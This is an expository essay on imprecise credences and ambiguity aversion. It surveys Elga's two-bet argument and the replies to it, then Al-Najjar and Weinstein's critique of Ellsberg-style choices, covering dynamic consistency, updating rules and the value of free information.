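The rule also passes the Sally test. Under it, Sally should refuse Bet B if she has refused Bet A or if Bet B is the only bet. She should take Bet B only if she already holds Bet A, because Bet B then removes a risk, which matters to someone who cares about money. Elga now accepts that the rule "escapes the criticisms" in his paper, though he notes that it has other surprising results, such as that people should sometimes pay to avoid information.

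He perhaps concedes too much here. His objection to exact prices also counts against the worst-case rule, which sets two exact prices, one for buying and one for selling. A defender can reply that the gap between them reflects the thin evidence, but the ends of the gap are as exact as its midpoint. Anyone who finds a price of exactly $45 suspicious should also doubt prices of exactly $10 and exactly $80.

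The second correction makes the midpoint rule look worse. Elga had said that the rule makes people bet just as if they had precise credences, but the philosopher Sarah Moss showed that this is false. Suppose one of the three horses in a race has dropped out, nobody knows which, and the other two are evenly matched. Each horse's probability of winning is between 0 and 0.5, so the midpoint rule values a $100 ticket on each horse at $25. It therefore values the three tickets at $75 in total, although together they are certain to pay $100. With precise credences, the three prices would add up to $100.

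The third correction swaps "first" and "second" in the discussion of Sequence, where Elga had mixed up Sally's two situations. The passage on Plan contains the same slip, which is not listed in the errata.

### Is refusing both bets irrational?

Elga admits he has no further argument for his main premise. He asks readers to imagine someone refusing both bets and to agree that this person is not perfectly rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong. In their view, refusing both bets can be permissible, and an argument like Elga's would also rule out incommensurable goods, which a person can neither rank nor regard as equally valuable.

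In a parallel case, someone cannot rank a career in music against a career in law, even if the music job pays $1,000 more. They trade the better-paid music job for the law job, then trade the law job for the music job at the lower salary. Neither trade gives them a job they consider worse than the one they gave up, but they end up $1,000 poorer. If this shows that their preferences are irrational, then no rational person can find two careers incomparable.

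This suggests that the trouble comes from incomplete preferences of any kind, and many people who think some careers are incomparable will not give up that view because of a story about two quick exchanges. It still doesn't make refusing both bets look sensible, since a person who made both exchanges within a minute, knowing the second would be offered, would look just as foolish.

Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the premise does not follow from the rule against choosing an option that is worse than another whatever happens. The person chooses whether to take Bet A and then whether to take Bet B, so they never choose between taking both bets and refusing both.

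Chandler himself replies by weakening the premise. He requires a person to take at least one bet only if they are certain that they will choose rationally later, know their own credal set, are certain that their credence in H will not change, and will remember what they did about Bet A. The worst-case rule satisfies this weaker principle for every range of credences. If the lowest credence in H is above 0.4, a person who refuses Bet A will take Bet B, because its expected value is positive on every credence in the set. If the lowest credence is 0.4 or less, refusing Bet A has an expected value of zero or less on that credence, whatever the person does next. Taking Bet A has a worst-case expected value of at least $5, since they can add Bet B, so the rule requires them to take it.

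Chandler also proves that permissive rules violate the weaker principle. Suppose again that the range is 0.1 to 0.8, and that the person thinks they are equally likely to take Bet B whether or not they take Bet A. Refusing Bet A then has the higher expected value at 0.8, where the bet is worth −$5. Afterward, refusing Bet B has the higher expected value at 0.1. Elga could accept Chandler's extra conditions without much loss, because they fit the well-informed person Elga describes. His argument would then still count against permissive rules, but not against imprecise credences in general.

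In *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), Moss defends refusing both bets in some cases. She compares a person with imprecise credences to someone facing a moral dilemma, who may settle on one course of action and later change their mind without being irrational. A person can likewise act on one precise credence function from their set and later identify with another. As Mahtani reports, Moss thinks refusing both bets can be rational if the person "genuinely changes her mind between bets", which usually takes time and some mental effort. Mahtani accepts this but replies that Elga's bets come in quick succession and may concern a claim hardly worth agonizing over. Moss's comparison therefore helps more with slower decisions than with Elga's example.

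### Imprecision as vagueness

Another way to defend imprecise credences is to treat them like vague words. Some people are definitely bald and others definitely not, but there are several acceptable places to draw the line between them. On one standard theory of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true wherever we acceptably draw the line. Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, applies this theory to credences. On this view, someone with a credal set has a single credence in H, but it is indeterminate which number in the range it is. The ordinary rule still applies, so they should choose the option with the highest expected value. If that option varies across the range, it is indeterminate whether a choice is rational.

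In Elga's case, it is indeterminate whether refusing Bet A is rational, and likewise for Bet B. But on every probability function in the set, at least one of the refusals is a mistake. A person who refuses both bets has therefore definitely done something irrational, although it is indeterminate which refusal was irrational.

Roberts can also answer the Sally objection. Suppose she has refused Bet A and is considering Bet B. Relative to the members with a credence below 0.4, refusing Bet A was a mistake and taking Bet B would be a second one. So it is not definitely true that she must take Bet B. Whether she should take it is indeterminate in exactly the same way when it is the only bet on offer. Rationality therefore requires the same of her in both situations, as Elga demanded, and refusing both bets is still definitely irrational.

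Susanna Rinard developed the same idea into a full theory in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015). An action is definitely permissible if every member of the credal set permits it, definitely impermissible if every member forbids it, and otherwise indeterminate. Rinard rejects the assumption, shared by Elga and most of his critics, that a decision theory must classify every action as either permissible or impermissible. This is a good answer to Elga's argument, but it leaves people without guidance in just the cases where they were unsure what to do. Sally learns that refusing both bets would be a mistake, but not which one to take.

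Seamus Bradley's *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019) raises a different problem, arguing that Rinard's and Moss's theories cannot make sense of someone who keeps preferring known odds over a series of choices. Suppose a person chooses a $100 ticket on an event with a known chance of 0.49 over a $100 ticket on H. Later, they unexpectedly get a second choice, and take another ticket with a known chance of 0.49 over a ticket on not-H. The first choice is best only for members with a credence in H of 0.49 or less, and the second only for members with 0.51 or more. No member approves of both, so on Rinard's theory the person has definitely made a mistake. The worst-case rule, by contrast, recommends both choices when the credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8, because the lowest expected values of the tickets on H and not-H are $10 and $20.

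The example is a serious objection only if preferring known odds in this way is rational. Many defenders of imprecise credences think it is, and see allowing this preference as an attraction of the view. Someone who defends imprecise credences only as a response to thin evidence can accept Rinard's verdict.

### Does the worst-case rule fit how people bet?

Mahtani attacks the replies that depend on working backward. She argues that when people seem to have imprecise credences, their betting is usually unstable, meaning that they could easily have chosen differently with the same evidence and preferences. She compares this to glancing at a large jar of sweets and having to say whether it contains at least 150. People will give an answer, but they could as easily have given the other one. Similarly, someone whose credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8 will either buy or decline a $45 ticket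 that pays $100 if it rains, but could easily have done the opposite.

If their betting is unstable, they cannot predict what they will do about Bet B. The calculation in the table then fails, because it requires them to know their second choice when they make their first. Mahtani therefore adds a condition to Elga's challenge. The rule must forbid refusing both bets, but it must also respect the instability that made imprecise credences plausible.

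The worst-case and midpoint rules fail the new condition because they make betting too predictable. Narrow fails it too if betting can also vary over time. Suppose a bookmaker offers two tickets at ten o'clock, each paying $1 if it rains, for 50 and 51 cents. The customer buys both, but the tickets blow away, and five minutes later the bookmaker makes the same offers again. Mahtani thinks a sensible customer might now refuse both. Under Narrow, buying both tickets the first time raised the bottom of the customer's range to at least 0.51, so refusing the 50-cent ticket would be irrational. Plan and Sequence can allow the refusal by applying only to special series of choices, such as Elga's two bets, but they still face his Sally objection.

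Mahtani thinks Elga's own view has a similar problem. If people with precise credences can still bet unstably, their precise credences do not explain why they should accept at least one of the bets. If precise credences require stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational. Saying that people merely fall short of an ideal does not help, because refusing both bets is foolish in the everyday sense.

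Mahtani's argument works best against someone who believes in imprecise credences because people waver. Joyce and Levi believe in them because the evidence does not support any exact number. A person who follows the worst-case rule can accept that reason and still bet predictably, by always refusing both to buy and to sell the ticket at $45. Mahtani asks why anyone would say that a perfectly stable bettor lacks precise credences, and this refusal is one reason to say so. Her argument does show that the worst-case rule poorly describes how ordinary people deal with uncertainty.

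### Altruists and unforeseen consequences

In July 2026, Vasco Grilo posted Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as possible, and used it to dismiss an argument associated with Anthony DiGiovanni. People are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions, especially in the distant future. According to the argument, their credences about whether an action does more good than harm should therefore be so imprecise that impartial altruism gives them no reason to prefer any action over another. Grilo replied that the argument "relies on unsharp probabilities", which he said Elga had shown to be irrational.

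Evan LaForge objected that Elga was wrong to treat the bets as separate decisions when the person knows about both. LaForge would refuse 2:1 odds on one of two unknown teams, but would take those odds on both teams because that guarantees a profit. Likewise, an altruist who is unsure about two causes might find that supporting both is clearly better than doing nothing. LaForge later conceded that this was close to Sequence. The example also leaves out the difficult part of Elga's case, where the person has already refused the first bet.

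Michael St Jules had a better answer. A person who takes Bet A at the start cannot end up refusing both bets, but one who refuses it might, unless they can guarantee that they will take Bet B. This gives them a reason to take Bet A even if the expected values of the bets do not settle whether they should. Grilo objected that people with imprecise credences are supposed to be free to take or refuse Bet A. St Jules replied, "They don't have to in every case", since Bet A would still be optional if no other bet were coming.

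This proposal avoids most of Elga's objections. It makes refusing Bet A the mistake, so it can treat Bet B the same way in both of Sally's situations. It needs neither a change of opinion nor a rule about keeping plans. But, oddly, it makes the bet a person must take depend on the order of the offers. If Bet B came first, the same reasoning would require them to take Bet B.

Jim Buhler asked Grilo why anyone should act on one precise credence and not another if several are equally appropriate, a question that matters more for altruists. Grilo answered that only one is ideally rational, though human beings can only approximate it. Elga does not argue for that claim. If the same evidence can permit several precise credences, as Elga allows, two altruists with the same evidence and values could be equally rational and prefer opposite actions. Grilo needs a further argument that the evidence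 favors one of these credences. He admitted that even with precise credences, the choice between very uncertain projects would be "close to arbitrary".

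## Al-Najjar and Weinstein on the rationality of ambiguity aversion

The worst-case rule survives Elga's two bets, but nobody in that example learns anything about the weather between Bet A and Bet B. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that when information becomes available between one choice and the next, people who prefer known odds will do things most economists consider irrational, such as refusing free information.

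### The Ellsberg urn

An urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone will draw one ball, and each ticket below pays $10 if the ball has a color named on it.

| Ticket | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $10 | $0 | $0 | $3.33 |
| Red | $0 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | $10 | $0 | $10 | $3.33 |
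| Red or yellow | $0 | $10 | $10 | $6.67 |

People usually choose the ticket for black over the ticket for red, and the ticket for "red or yellow" over the ticket for "black or yellow". The tickets they choose have known probabilities of winning, 1/3 and 2/3. No single probability function fits both choices. The first requires black to be more probable than red. The second requires "red or yellow" to be more probable than "black or yellow", and since yellow is on both tickets, red must be more probable than black.

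The choices also break the sure-thing principle, a foundation of Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some circumstance, that amount should not affect the choice between them. The tickets on black and on red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to $10 turns them into the other two tickets, so anyone who preferred the ticket on black should also prefer the ticket on black or yellow.

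The worst-case rule produces the usual choices. Every member of the credal set gives black a probability of 1/3, while red can have any probability from 0 to 2/3 and yellow gets the rest. In each pair, the option people usually choose has the higher value in the last column of the table.

### Whom the critique targets

Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize economists who treat the Ellsberg choices as rational, explain them by relaxing the sure-thing principle, and regard attitudes to ambiguity as a matter of taste. These economists keep the rest of Savage's theory, including the assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Truman Bewley instead dropped completeness. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2008), a draft with the same worked examples, expressly leaves his approach aside,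 and the published article also leaves out models inspired by classical statistics. The critique therefore does not directly apply to people who follow the permissive rule and have no preference between many of their options.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein want to avoid judging rationality by the axioms in dispute, so they borrow a test from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who did much to found the literature they criticize. By this test, a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone analyzes it for them without adding new information. For example, people often judge an event less likely than a special case of it, and feel embarrassed once they understand the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people should be just as embarrassed by the consequences of the Ellsberg choices.

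### A cost already paid

In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main example, a person first decides whether to pay an amount S for a bet that pays $10 if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, they get a free $10 bet on either black or red.

Betting on black without paying is the same as holding the ticket on black, whose lowest expected value is $3.33. Paying and betting on red is the same as holding the ticket on red or yellow, minus S, so its lowest expected value is $6.67 − S. Under the worst-case rule, the best plan is therefore to pay and bet on red if S is below 10/3 (about $3.33), and to bet on black without paying if S is higher. The person would pay $3, for example, but not $4.

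Suppose the ball turns out not to be yellow. The person must now choose between black and red, and neither bet can recover any money they spent. Yet someone who sticks to the best plan bets on red if they paid $3 earlier, and on black if the price was $4 and they kept their money. Economics teachers tell students to ignore such sunk costs.

The label "sunk cost" is slightly unfair. Siniscalchi points out in his invited reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, that the cost only determines whether the person pays. Even if it were zero, the person would still bet differently after paying than after not paying. The bets differ because of the $10 prize for yellow, which made red attractive by giving the whole plan a known 2/3 chance of winning. But yellow is no longer possible, so someone who still bets on red is responding to a prize they cannot win, which is odd even without the sunk cost.

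### Four ways to handle the conflict

A person could instead conditionalize every member of their credal set when they learn that the ball isn't yellow. Their credence in black then widens from exactly 1/3 to the range from 1/3 to 1, and their credence in red ranges from 0 to 2/3. (This is less extreme than the widening in White's coin game, because learning that the ball is yellow would make the credence in black 0.) Under the worst-case rule, the bet on black is now worth $3.33 and the bet on red is worth nothing, so the person bets on black even if they had paid and planned to bet on red.

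This updating is fact-based, meaning that preferences after learning an event depend only on that event, not on earlier plans or on outcomes now ruled out. But it violates dynamic consistency, which requires people to keep preferring the plan they judged best beforehand. As Siniscalchi notes, economists already knew that satisfying both conditions amounts to accepting the sure-thing principle. The Ellsberg choices violate that principle, so anyone who makes them must give up at least part of one condition.

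A naive person does not expect to change their mind. Suppose they can have the ticket on black or yellow for free, or pay $1 for another arrangement. This arrangement pays $10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, they are told so and can then bet on black or red. They pay the $1, planning to bet on red, because that plan is worth at least $5.67. But when they learn that the ball isn't yellow, they bet on black instead. They have then paid $1 for the equivalent of the ticket on black or yellow, which they could have had for free. Siniscalchi agrees that this is irrational, since they are worse off whichever ball comes up.

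A more sophisticated person expects to switch and chooses accordingly. Suppose they can choose between the two-color tickets immediately, or first find out for free whether the ball is yellow. If they choose immediately, they take the ticket on red or yellow, worth at least $6.67. If they find out first, they know they will bet on black unless the ball is yellow. That is equivalent to holding the ticket on black or yellow, worth at least $3.33. They would therefore pay up to $3.33 not to find out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that a statistician who chose to ignore some of the available data should feel embarrassed.

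Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff preserve the original plan by changing how people update. In the version with a $3 cost, a person who has paid discards every probability function that gave red less than 1/6 before updating the others. Their credence in red then runs from 1/3 to 2/3. Black and red are now tied at $3.33, so the person can bet on red as planned. A person who hasn't paid discards nothing, and their credence in red runs from 0 to 2/3. The two people have learned the same thing about the same urn, but their beliefs differ because they made different plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that states that change this way should not be called beliefs, since economists expect beliefs to respond only to information.

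Siniscalchi shares this worry and gives a cleaner example, in which a prize the person can no longer win determines whether the odds seem ambiguous. This time the urn has 90 balls, of which 30 are black and no more than 30 are red. The person will get a prize if the ball is yellow, and can otherwise bet $1 on black or red. If the yellow prize is $1, betting on red is one of the best plans. To keep it among the best once the person learns that the ball isn't yellow, the updating rule discards every probability function except the one that gives each color 1/3, so the person's credence in red becomes exactly 1/2. If the yellow prize is $0, the rule keeps every function, and the credence in red ranges from 0 to 1/2.

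Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider take a fourth approach, which avoids changes of mind by limiting the kinds of information the theory covers. They require the credal set to be "rectangular", which means that if we combine one member's probabilities for what the person will learn with another member's probabilities after learning it, the result also belongs to the set. The set meets this requirement if the person will learn whether the ball is black, because every member gives black the same probability. It doesn't if they will learn whether the ball is yellow. One member gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and another gives black a probability of 1/3 if the ball isn't yellow. Combining them gives black a probability of 1/9, which no member does, because a third of the balls are black.

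Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a theory of rational choice should give guidance for any information people receive. Adding the missing combinations would make the set rectangular, but one of them gives probability 1 to the ball being black. The lowest expected value of the ticket on red or yellow would then fall from $6.67 to $0, and the person would no longer make the second Ellsberg choice.

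### Is it irrational to refuse free information?

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who has precise credences, updates by conditionalization and maximizes expected value. Such a person can always ignore what they learn and choose as they would have anyway, so choosing the best option after learning is, on average, at least as good as choosing one in advance.

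Siniscalchi's variation on the urn game shows how information can help. Without information, the person chooses between a ticket that pays $10 if the ball is black or yellow and one that pays $10 if it is red. If they first learn whether the ball is yellow, they can take the black-or-yellow ticket when it is and still choose either ticket when it isn't. For a Bayesian with credences of 1/3 in black, 1/2 in red and 1/6 in yellow, either ticket has an expected value of $5 without the information. With it, they take the black-or-yellow ticket if the ball is yellow and the red ticket otherwise, which raises the expected value to $6.67.

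Under the worst-case rule, the same plan, which wins on both red and yellow, would also be worth at least $6.67, compared with $3.33 for the best choice without information. But the person knows that they will bet on black once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, so they expect to gain nothing. Siniscalchi concludes that they do value information, but also value the ability to commit to a choice. If they could commit to a plan in advance, free information could never hurt them. In the earlier game, they avoid information only because they expect it to change their choice in a way they now dislike.

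People often have good reasons to restrict their future choices, as when a smoker throws away cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think ambiguity aversion is different because people who dislike the results of their approach to uncertainty can change that approach, while a smoker cannot get rid of a craving by thinking about it. They predict that people who foresee the conflict "are unlikely to persist in ambiguity aversion". Siniscalchi replies that if people have reconsidered their preferences and kept them, calling those preferences irrational only expresses the critics' own taste for dynamic consistency.

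Under the regret test, this is partly a question about what people do on reflection. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against Savage's principle, and most of those who had violated it did not change their minds. But those arguments concerned single choices, while Al-Najjar and Weinstein's case depends on what people would think after seeing themselves pay to avoid learning a fact about the urn. Siniscalchi explains why someone might do this, but paying to keep information from a later self who wants the same things is still hard to defend.

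Bradley and Steele returned to the problem in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016). They prefer decision rules that merely permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that sometimes require them to avoid it, such as the worst-case rule. Under a permissive rule, Good's theorem holds for each member of the credal set as long as the person keeps acting on that member. The danger is that they might act on one member before learning something and on another afterward. This is a reasonable defense of imprecise credences, but it does not help the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize, who insist on complete preferences.

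### A good habit in the wrong place?

If the Ellsberg choices are mistakes, we need to explain why so many people make them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid unknown odds out of a habit that usually serves them well. Someone who offers a bet or sells a used car often knows more than the other party, and may even be able to change the odds, so avoiding unknown odds is sensible in such cases. People then carry the habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn.

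On this account, an investor should worry about unknown odds when the seller may know more, but much less when both sides are equally ignorant. A simple taste for known odds would not distinguish the two cases. Howard Raiffa had already suggested in 1961 that people could escape unknown odds by tossing a coin. If someone can choose between betting on red and yellow and lets a fair coin decide, their chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the mix of the two colors, the same as for a bet on black.

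The main experimental evidence they cite comes from Yoram Halevy's *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007). Halevy asked 142 people to price bets on four urns, each with ten red or black balls. The first had five of each color, and the second had an unknown mixture. For the third, the number of red balls was drawn at random from 0 to 10. The fourth was equally likely to be all red or all black. Participants chose which color to bet on, so the chance of winning was 1/2 for every urn except possibly the second. Someone who correctly combines the probabilities of the two stages should price bets on the third and fourth urns the same as bets on the first.

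About 80% of the participants were not neutral about ambiguity, and 84% failed to treat the two-stage bets as equivalent to the simple one. Of those who treated the bets as equivalent, 96% were neutral about ambiguity, compared with 5% of the others. This fits the idea that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, although the 96% figure comes from only 23 people. The prices don't show why participants valued the bets differently. Some may have been unable to multiply the probabilities, while others may have disliked two-stage gambles.

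Later studies differ on how close the link is. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found a weaker one in 2015. But in a 2019 study of Caltech students, Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv found a very close correlation between the two attitudes after correcting for measurement error. Caltech students can presumably multiply probabilities, so lack of mathematical skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

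Ambiguity aversion is also less general than the original urn example suggests. Experiments have usually confirmed it for bets that offer gains, especially when the chance of winning is moderate or high, but in some studies of losses most people preferred the unknown odds. The habit explanation has trouble accounting for this, since people who suspect that the odds are rigged should be at least as wary when they stand to lose. Siniscalchi also doubts that a misplaced habit could explain the same pattern across so many countries and age groups, and notes that some experiments have tried to control for such a habit.

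The leading theories of ambiguity aversion also conflict with some evidence. In *Ambiguity Aversion with Three Outcomes*, Chen and Schonger offered participants two bets that four of these theories treat as equally good. In three experiments, participants preferred the bet whose ambiguity concerned the low payoffs. Participants were more likely to be indifferent between the two bets if their choices between gambles with known odds avoided the Allais paradox, another common violation of Savage's theory.

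### The other replies and the rejoinder

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that when people lack the information to justify any particular probability function, choosing one is arbitrary, and it can be more rational to admit this. Rationality may then require a compromise between consistency and justification. Their argument resembles Joyce's defense of imprecise credences. It is a good reason not to invent a precise probability, but it does not by itself explain why someone should judge each option by its worst case.

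Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, argues that the problems do not affect ambiguity models in general, since many of the criticisms do not apply to newer ones. This reply can succeed only in part, because any theory that allows the Ellsberg choices must give up some fact-based updating or some dynamic consistency, by the result Siniscalchi describes. Mukerji also thinks that Ellsberg's urn is a poor guide to why reasonable people might be cautious about ambiguity in real life, and that the models can explain economic behavior whether or not it is rational.

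Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that existing theories fail to show that the Ellsberg choices are rational, but he rejects the critics' standard of consistency. He thinks people facing ambiguity should look for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, and that which choice is robust can legitimately depend on the other options available.

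Bonanno, van Hees and colleagues (2009), in *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion*, explain that they sent the comments to Al-Najjar and Weinstein and invited a rejoinder, which appeared in the same issue. In their original critique, Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already addressed the suggestion that the models need only describe behavior. They point out that these models often assume that people who make the Ellsberg choices also calculate optimal investments and plan their savings perfectly. If the choices come from an error in handling probabilities, economists need evidence that the same people get the harder calculations right.
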